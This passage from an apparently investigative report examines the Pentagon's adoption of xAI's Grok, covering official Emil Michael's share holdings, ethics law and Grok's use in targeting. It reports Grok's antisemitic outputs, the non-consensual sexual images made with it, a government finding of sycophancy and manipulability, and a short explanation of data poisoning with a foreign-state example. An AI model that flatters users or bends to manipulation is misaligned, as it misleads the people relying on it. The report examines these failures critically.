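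The Senate confirmed Michael by 54 votes to 43 on 14 May 2025 (Edwards, *Emil Michael Confirmed as DOD Under Secretary for Research & Engineering*, 2025). That gave him until 12 August to sell the listed investments. He took office on 20 May, according to his office's announcement, *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025). Hegseth met Musk and the xAI team the next day, and xAI won its first contract eight weeks later. If Michael already held his xAI shares, he had to stay out of that contract as well.

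### When he sold

IBTimes UK reported that Michael sold his xAI shares on 9 January 2026, 18 days after the department's agreement with the company. The Office of Government Ethics' public list of certificates of divestiture includes five for Michael, numbered 116 to 119 and 297 in its 2025 series. The list is consistent with a late sale but does not prove it, because it omits the certificates' dates and the assets they cover.

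The certificate numbers roughly indicate the dates. The office signed numbers 174 to 178, for Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, on 12 August 2025, according to its *Certificate of Divestiture* (2025). Michael's first four therefore probably came before his deadline, and his fifth came after it. The 2025 series runs to at least 319, so if the office worked at a steady pace, number 297 dates from around early December. That estimate could easily be wrong by several weeks.

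A certificate from that time would be consistent with a sale in early January. If it covered xAI, it would also show that ethics officials had recognised the conflict before the sale, and possibly before the agreement of 22 December. But it may have covered something else. An attachment to the certificate lists the assets covered, so publishing the attachment would show whether xAI was among them.

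A late certificate would not necessarily mean that Michael had broken his promise to sell. The 90-day deadline applied only to the investments on his list, and an official can acquire a conflict later when a company he has invested in starts winning government work. But if he held xAI through one of the listed funds, a January sale was almost five months late unless he had an extension.

#### The rise in xAI's value

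Anyone who held xAI shares through 2025 probably made a good return. Musk valued the company at $80 billion when it took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX valued it at about $250 billion when buying it in February 2026. xAI sold new shares in between, so the value of an early investor's stake rose by less than those two figures suggest.

The Pentagon's business with xAI probably explains little of that rise. The December agreement had no published price, while xAI announced in early January that it had raised $20 billion from investors. A shareholder who sold that week would have benefited mainly from investors' enthusiasm for AI companies.

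This weakens the suggestion that Michael used his office to raise the price, but it does not help him under section 208, which applies even if an official makes no profit. The buyer's identity could also matter, because private shares have no market price and a friendly buyer could overpay. The standard form for reporting a sale gives the date and a value range, but not the buyer's name.

### Whether he took part

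The December agreement meets most of the conditions in section 208. It was a particular matter, xAI was a party to it, and shareholders stood to gain if the agreement helped the company. If Michael knowingly held shares at the time, the remaining question is whether he took part in the agreement personally and substantially.

Michael's job makes it plausible that he dealt with xAI himself. The Department of War's official biography, *Emil Michael*, describes him as overseeing the department's "entire research, development, and prototyping enterprise". He also personally negotiated with Anthropic and its chief executive over the use of its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026). But he may have handed xAI to a deputy because of a conflict of interest, as the rules would have required.

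Hegseth's AI strategy memo is dated 9 January, the day Michael reportedly sold his shares, so officials must have drafted it while he still held them. Most of the memo is broad policy, to which section 208 does not apply. Its instruction to favour companies that deliver new models within 30 days comes closer to being covered, since only a few companies make such models. If Michael helped write that instruction, he may have needed to recuse himself from that work too.

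Recusal records could largely show whether Michael obeyed the law. An official with a serious conflict of interest usually tells staff in writing which companies' matters he or she can't handle and names someone else to decide them. A dated notice covering xAI, together with the name of the person who approved the December agreement, would be strong evidence that Michael complied. If there was no notice, he could still have stayed out of decisions about xAI, but the department would need emails and meeting records to show it.

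Michael also promised to certify within 90 days of his confirmation that he had complied with his ethics agreement. The standard form, the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification* (2025), has separate sections for sales, interim recusals and other recusals, and the office posts completed forms publicly. His form would help show whether he was complying at the time of the July contract, but it would be less useful for December because it was due four months earlier.

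Outsiders can ask for recusal records. In June 2020, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) requested the recusal statement of Michael Griffin, who then held the Pentagon post that Emil Michael now holds (*Freedom of Information Act Request*, 2020). The department could answer a similar request for Emil Michael's records from May 2025 to January 2026 with little effort.

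### Michael's stake in another AI company

Michael kept a multimillion-dollar stake in Perplexity, an AI search company, while he led the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic's Rival* (2026), a republished investigation by The Lever, described Perplexity as a direct competitor of Anthropic and suggested that he had a financial incentive to favour certain AI companies. Gizmodo made a similar point about his hard push to ban Anthropic.

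His ethics agreement let him keep the Perplexity shares as long as he stayed out of matters with a direct and predictable effect on them. The Anthropic dispute probably had no such effect, because Perplexity was not competing to replace Claude on the classified systems and so gained little from Anthropic's removal.

xAI gained much more, because it was the first company to sign up as a possible replacement. Section 208 would therefore be a bigger concern if Michael had acted against Anthropic while he still owned part of xAI. The exact date of his talk with Hegseth after the Venezuela raid matters, because the raid came only days before the reported sale.

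If the reported date is right, Michael had sold his xAI shares by the time the dispute became public in February, so Section 208 no longer barred him from official matters involving the company. Lazarus (2026) reports in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* that he warned that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options. He could have raised that objection without ever owning shares in an AI company.

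### The endorsement rule and the Starbase speech

Another regulation, 5 CFR 2635.702, bars executive branch employees, including Hegseth, from using their position to endorse "any product, service or enterprise". It also bars them from using public office for the private gain of friends. They may use their position to promote a company only when a law authorises it or when they are recognising the company under an official award or certification scheme.

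Its wording covers companies as well as products, so Hegseth's praise for SpaceX is at least open to question. The announcement about Grok is easier to defend, because a defense secretary has to be able to tell staff which software they will get and who supplies it. Hegseth did not tell anyone outside the department to buy Grok.

Clearer cases usually involve an official speaking to consumers or investors. In 2017 Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Trump, told television viewers to buy Ivanka Trump's products. The Office of Government Ethics recommended that the White House consider disciplining her, but the White House did not discipline her. In March 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recommended Tesla shares on television. Hegseth's speech was different because he presented SpaceX as an example of how the department should work.

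In Fort Worth earlier that day, he said he hoped Lockheed Martin would win more contracts, which was arguably closer to an endorsement. If the Starbase speech broke the rule, the Fort Worth speech probably did too, so the rule is a poor test of whether he favoured Musk in particular. The rule is also weak in practice, because the penalty is discipline and only the president can discipline a cabinet secretary.

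### The rules for Musk

While Musk was a special government employee, section 208 barred him from working as an official on matters that affected his companies. Other laws limited what he could do on the companies' behalf. Regular federal employees generally may not represent a private company before any part of the government. Special government employees may, except in matters they have worked on as officials or, after 60 days of service, in matters before their own agency.

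This matters for the xAI team's meeting with Hegseth on 21 May 2025. Musk's government job was at the White House, so the law probably allowed him to argue for xAI at the Pentagon unless he had worked on the same matter as an official. DOGE had staff at the Pentagon, so whether Musk had any part in AI purchasing there is important.

After he left government at the end of that month, section 207 of the same title applied. It permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government for someone else on a specific contract or similar matter that they worked on in office. The ban lasts two years for matters that were under their responsibility in their last year but that they did not work on. Some senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old agency.

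These rules did not prevent Musk from introducing Hegseth at Starbase, because the Pentagon was not his former agency and a welcome speech about Star Trek was not an attempt to influence a contract. The law would matter more if he had lobbied for xAI's July contract after working on it as an official, but no public evidence shows that he did. If his role in Project Meridian makes him a special government employee again, section 208 will again apply to him.

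### Other officials and their families

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, sold his stake in xAI. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that he had also sold shares in Amazon and Meta, but that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Like Musk, Sacks was a special government employee. Waivers let him work on AI policy while keeping other investments.

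Kathleen Clark, an ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in investments at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Selling his xAI stake removed the most direct conflict with the department's decisions on Grok. His continuing interests matter more for national AI policy than for the choice of xAI.

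Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months* (2026) reported that, according to a financial disclosure, Stephen Miller's wife, Katie, held up to $1 million in xAI stock. She often criticised rival chatbots and praised Grok on her podcast and online, but denied that anyone had paid her for the posts. As a private citizen, she may say what she likes about Grok, but Section 208 treats her shares as her husband's. While she held them, he had to stay out of particular matters affecting xAI unless he had a waiver. The disclosure does not show that he took part in any such matters.

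Michael Obadal, the Army's second-ranking civilian, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock on the day the company went public in June 2026 (Levinthal, 2026, *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor*). An Army spokesman said Obadal had used an ordinary online brokerage account, as any member of the public could. SpaceX had no Army contracts, and a holding of that size falls within the exemption for publicly traded shares. The purchase came five months after the Starbase event and has no bearing on the decisions made there.

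### The McClain purchase

Section 208 does not apply to members of Congress. The STOCK Act bars them from using non-public information from their work for personal profit and requires them to report share trades within 45 days.

Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House Republican Conference. Her husband bought between $100,001 and $250,000 of xAI stock on 15 December 2025, a week before the department announced its agreement with xAI. *GOP Leader's Family Buys xAI Stock Days Before Pentagon Integration* (Shaw, 2026) noted that McClain regularly met Trump and cabinet officials and had appeared with the president at a White House event on car prices on 3 December. McClain reported the purchase on 7 January, well within the deadline. Her office did not respond to Shaw's questions.

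Shaw found no public evidence that McClain had inside information about the Pentagon's plans. The plan to add Grok to GenAI.mil had been public for six days when he bought the shares, which makes the timing less striking. xAI was also about to complete its $20 billion funding round, a much bigger reason for investors to be interested.

It would still be useful to know how McClain's husband got the shares. xAI was not publicly traded, so he had to buy from an existing shareholder or take part in a funding round, and being allowed to invest in a sought-after private company can itself be a favour. In the week of the Starbase speech, House Republicans were advancing a bill that would have limited future share purchases by members of Congress without making them sell shares they already owned.

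## Whether Grok was held to the same standard as other models

To show that Grok got special treatment, critics would need evidence that the department knew of serious faults in it, and that similar faults stopped, or would have stopped, another supplier. Being equally lenient with every AI company would not favour any of them. Critics have plenty of evidence that officials knew of Grok's faults, but comparing it with its rivals is much harder because the department does not appear to have published safety test results for any of the models it uses.

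### What Hegseth could have known in January

Grok had already caused two public scandals when Hegseth spoke at Starbase. In one, in July 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced other antisemitic posts. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told DefenseScoop that the cause was an updated system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before users type anything. Such a fault is quick to fix, but a supplier can also change a model's behavior through the system prompt after the customer has tested it.

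In the second scandal, which was still growing, people used Grok around the new year to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). The Pentagon did not answer questions about the images at the time. In January, Musk announced that only paying customers would be able to use the image tools.

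Researchers later estimated that Grok had made more than three million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children. Warren quoted those figures in her March letter to Hegseth, citing press reports published after the Starbase speech. She did not explain how the researchers reached them, so they are best treated as rough estimates. Hegseth could not have known the figures on 12 January, but he could have known about the images and the investigation.

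Both scandals involved the public version of Grok, and military staff were to get a separate one. The scandals are better evidence of how carefully xAI tests its products than of how Grok would answer a question about supply chains. Warren's letter also cites an incident closer to the Pentagon's concerns. In August 2025 the BBC reported that hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok had appeared in Google search results. A customer with sensitive documents has reason to worry about that even if its staff never use Grok to generate images.

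### What government reviewers found

Several parts of the government had also reviewed Grok themselves, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). The article relies heavily on anonymous sources, and the reviews are not public. Warren's letter quotes the article and so does not independently confirm the findings.

| Reviewers | Date | Reported findings |
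|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 2024 | Security concerns particular to Grok, which Claude and other models did not raise |
| CDAO | During the Biden administration | Training data hard to trace, weak guardrails, too little testing by xAI, and a failure to follow federal standards for responsible AI |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Report in circulation by February 2026 | A broad tendency to comply with unsafe requests when run without extra safeguards |
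| The Pentagon's responsible AI team | Memos from before mid-February 2026 | Safety problems, and doubts that Grok met government ethics and standards |

The NSA's review matters most here because it compared Grok with other models, and Grok did worse. The finding discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using it. But the review was 14 months old when Hegseth spoke and predated Grok 3, so a newer model may or may not have had the same weaknesses. Nothing public shows whether the NSA repeated the review before the department approved Grok for classified use in February 2026.

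xAI's late arrival in the market may not fully explain why it was late to win its first Pentagon contract. According to the Journal's sources, the CDAO had considered Grok under Biden and declined to pursue it. One of the office's complaints was that xAI had not done enough red teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses before others do. By July 2025 the office had new leaders and xAI had a better model, but the department has not said whether xAI had dealt with the earlier objections.

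Wilkins wrote in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* that the GSA considered Grok too easy to manipulate and sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model could support an intelligence analyst's mistaken theory when a warning would be more useful. The Pentagon may have seen Grok's tendency to oblige users partly as an advantage, since Hegseth had promised to reject models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Officials also found Grok good at playing an enemy, which is useful in war games.

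#### Data poisoning

People who had reviewed Grok for the government told the Journal that it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or slanted material in the data a model relies on to make its answers wrong. For example, a hostile government could publish hundreds of pages with the same false claim about a port, hoping that a model will later repeat it confidently to a military planner, who would see no sign of tampering.

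Grok's connection to X could make this worse. The department presented access to information from X as a benefit of the December agreement, but anyone can post there, including foreign intelligence services. The risk is greater if the military version treats posts as reliable information, and the department has not said whether it does.

#### The GSA's mixed treatment of Grok

The GSA tests the main commercial models in the same way. Its AI chief, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency had developed a red-teaming method that measures both performance and harm, and he acknowledged the recent controversy over Grok. No other agency has publicly described anything closer to a shared standard.

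Grok did not get the same treatment as its rivals at the GSA. When the agency announced its 42-cent deal for Grok in September 2025, federal staff could try models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Google on a platform called USAi, but not Grok. The Journal reported that safety concerns were the main reason, and that GSA officials were told in early 2026 to put xAI's logo on the platform anyway. The logo was added, but Grok was still unavailable there. The agency's technical staff therefore seem to have been stricter with Grok than with other models, while its purchasing arm sold Grok to the whole government.

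#### The departure of the responsible AI chief

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, stepped down in mid-February 2026. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that he left partly because he thought safety and governance had become an afterthought in the rush to expand AI. His team had sent its memos on Grok up the chain of command.

Johnson has not publicly confirmed that account. When the Journal asked him, he pointed to a LinkedIn post in which he praised his staff and said they had continually faced "impossible situations". His reported complaint was also about the department's whole approach to AI, not just Grok, so it supports the view that the Pentagon lowered its standards for everyone at least as well as the view that it made an exception for Musk.

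### How officials and xAI replied

The department did not address the warnings directly. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, told the Journal that the department was excited to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future". Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, said the agency had put Grok through a thorough internal review, had followed its established procedures and would keep selling Grok.

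Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal. The only reported reply from xAI is in Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a short summary of press reports. According to the summary, GSA head Ed Forst took his concerns to the White House, and chief of staff Susie Wiles called xAI, which told her it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes. A separate platform would largely address the complaint about sexualised images on X, but it would do less about data poisoning or sycophancy, which can come from the model itself.

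An essay in the legal blog Notice & Comment argued that federal agencies are breaking the government's own AI rules by using Grok and must suspend it until they complete a full safety review. The argument is probably stronger for civilian agencies than for the Pentagon's classified networks, because some White House AI guidance exempts national security systems.

Khlaaf had a wider concern about the department's work with all four AI companies. She told DefenseScoop in August 2025 that independent testing had always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and she worried that the department was abandoning it. Warren asked Hegseth in March whether the department had put Grok through the test and evaluation process normal for other military purchases. If the department skipped that process for Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT alike, it did not hold Grok to a different standard.

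Anthropic is the only AI supplier that the department is known to have tried to remove. Claude had raised fewer concerns than Grok in the NSA's review, and Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told the Journal that he did not think the two were "peers in performance". The department still tried to remove Claude but approved Grok for classified work, because xAI accepted "all lawful use" and Anthropic did not. The department applied that condition to both companies, so it can say it was consistent, but the condition has nothing to do with whether a model is safe or secure.

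### Why Grok reached GenAI.mil seven months late

Military staff got Grok on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, the same day as ChatGPT, although Hegseth had promised in front of Musk that it would launch in January. When he made that promise, Hegseth had just set up a board that could waive the department's own rules. The launch would have been an obvious opportunity for officials to approve Grok without the usual checks if they had been willing to do so.

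Nobody has publicly explained the delay, and neither xAI nor SpaceX responded to questions from Vincent, who reported the launch. The best clue is that Grok and ChatGPT launched on the same day. The department's plan to add ChatGPT became public on 9 February, so OpenAI also waited more than six months. A problem with Grok alone would not have delayed ChatGPT unless the department wanted to launch them together, so the cause was more likely something that affected both, such as security approval or work on the platform itself.

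Security approval is known to be slow. Hegseth complained about it at Starbase, and Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, has written that getting a model certified for classified networks takes enormous resources. SpaceX's purchase of xAI may have added some paperwork, since the product arrived under a new name, Starshield AI's Grok for Government. The agencies' warnings may also have led the department to ask xAI for changes, which would count in the department's favour, but no official has said so.

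The Department of War announced that Grok was accredited for restricted but unclassified information at Impact Level 5, the same grade as Gemini and ChatGPT. The department therefore treated the three models equally by the one standard it has made public. That standard is narrow, and a sycophantic model could meet it. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* pointed out that the approval covers the computing environment and the information a tool may handle, and does not establish which model is more accurate or suits a particular job.

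The department suggested that staff use Grok for tasks such as market research and supply chain management. When reporters asked whether GenAI.mil's new tools could also help with intelligence analysis, targeting or decisions about using force, a Pentagon official cited the Impact Level 5 certification and did not address those uses, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

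After the break with Anthropic, 25 experienced military users tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified work that Claude had been doing, according to PixelMind AI's *Inside GenAI.mil*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. If that is right, the same users tested Grok and its rivals, although xAI had already signed its classified agreement before the tests.

The delay is fairly weak evidence of caution. By June, more than two months before Grok was available for routine paperwork, the military was already using it in a system that helps choose targets. Security approval for a small number of classified users may differ from approval for three million staff. But if doubts about Grok's reliability had caused the delay, the department would be unlikely to have used it for targeting first.

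### What Stanley told the court about Grok

Grok's role in targeting became public through a lawsuit about air pollution. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI over gas turbines that power its data centres near Memphis, and the Justice Department asked a federal court to dismiss the case. The department attached a sworn statement by Stanley, dated 15 June 2026, on Grok's importance to the military.

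News accounts disagreed about what he had said. Common Dreams reported that Grok had "enabled" American forces to hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP wire story in Space War, credited the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-assisted targeting system, and reported that Grok was in use within it.

AFP's version is closer to what Stanley wrote. The Debrief's *Musk’s AI Chatbot Helped U.S. Forces Fire Missiles* printed his sentence in full, although its own summary described Grok as firing the missiles. Stanley wrote that "MSS frontier workflows", meaning procedures in Maven that use advanced AI models, enabled the strikes, and he presented the result as a sign of how much more efficient Grok had made military operations. He did not say that Grok had chosen a target or fired anything.

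Government lawyers helped cause the confusion. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the brief that accompanied Stanley's statement, made Grok the subject of the sentence and moved Maven into brackets. A reporter who read only the brief would reasonably have concluded that Grok enabled the strikes.

#### What the statement proves

Stanley's statement is good evidence that the military was using Grok by June 2026, because he made it under oath and runs the office responsible for the department's AI. He said Grok supported tasks including targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment. This makes it less likely that the department took on Grok as a gesture to Musk and then left it unused.

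It is much weaker evidence of how useful Grok was. Stanley gave no figure for the time saved and did not compare Grok with Claude, the model Maven had used first. The number of targets mainly reflects the size of the air campaign and of Maven itself, which grew out of a project begun in 2017.

The timing raises further doubt. The war began in late February, within days of the news that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. In March the government acknowledged that its forces were still using Claude in the war. Stanley did not say which 96 hours he meant. If he meant the first four days, Grok had barely arrived and Claude probably did most of the work that needed a general-purpose model. Grok could have contributed much more to a later wave of strikes.

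A month before he signed the statement, Stanley described the same campaign to Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). He credited Maven and the department's War Data Platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets, and did not mention Grok. He did not name any other company's model either, so little can be inferred from the omission about Grok's role. But it does mean that he publicly praised Grok's part in the war when xAI needed help in court, and not in his earlier account to Congress.

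A targeting system needs to be accurate as well as fast. In an analysis quoted by The Debrief, Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argued that reports of as many as 1,700 civilian deaths by May cast doubt on claims that AI had made the war more precise. Stanley did not identify any of the 2,000 targets, so outsiders cannot check whether Grok's work on them was accurate.

### The government's intervention in the turbine lawsuit

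xAI began running 18 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis, in the summer of 2025. By June 2026 it had 57, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The company describes them as temporary and mobile, and the state does not require an air permit for mobile generators that run for less than a year. xAI plans to replace them with a permanent power plant, which already has state permits, in early 2027.

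The NAACP argues that the turbines need federal permits regardless of the state's decision. Its lawyers at Earthjustice said the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and noted that the nearest homes are half a mile away. In April 2026 the NAACP asked the court to shut the turbines down until xAI gets permits, and to impose penalties of $124,426 for each day of violation. At that rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million.

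The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters when the government does not. The Justice Department argued that the government's right to join such a suit includes the right to end it, and that the Constitution leaves it to the president's officials to decide whether to seek penalties payable to the Treasury. It also argued that the court had no role in reviewing its reasons for ending the suit. Under that argument, the judge would not have to decide whether Stanley was right about Grok.

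Critics objected to both the government's help and its recipient. The government stepped in on 15 June, three days after SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, completed the largest stock market flotation in history. Abre' Conner of the NAACP complained that government bodies seemed to be protecting the "ultra-rich" at the expense of Black communities' health. Stanciuc (2026), in *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*, argued that the Pentagon had disclosed Grok's part in the war to keep a data centre running rather than to inform the public. The department had bought Musk's product and was now citing its use of it as a reason to spare his company a lawsuit.

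The national security argument is also hard to reconcile with Emil Michael's earlier statement that he wanted several suppliers so that the department could do without any one of them. Stanley wrote that xAI was one of only three companies able to support critical work on secret and top-secret networks, and that many military tools would suffer if it ran short of power or computing capacity. If Michael's plan was working, the department should have been able to manage a slowdown at xAI; otherwise, it had come to depend on Grok within months of approving it.

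Reasons other than favouritism could explain the Justice Department's intervention. Trump had made energy supply and American leadership in AI national priorities in January 2025. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also wanted the suit dismissed, citing xAI's $20 billion investment in the state. The department's constitutional argument would help any company facing a similar suit, whether or not the military used its products.

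It was still an unusual step. In an earlier Clean Air Act case against ExxonMobil, the federal government supported the citizens who sued. The NAACP told the court in July that no court had ever barred private groups from bringing such suits, according to MLex's *NAACP defends US case against xAI over air pollution* (2026). The fairest test of favouritism would be whether the Justice Department does the same for other AI companies when their neighbours sue over power plants, including companies whose owners are not close to the president.
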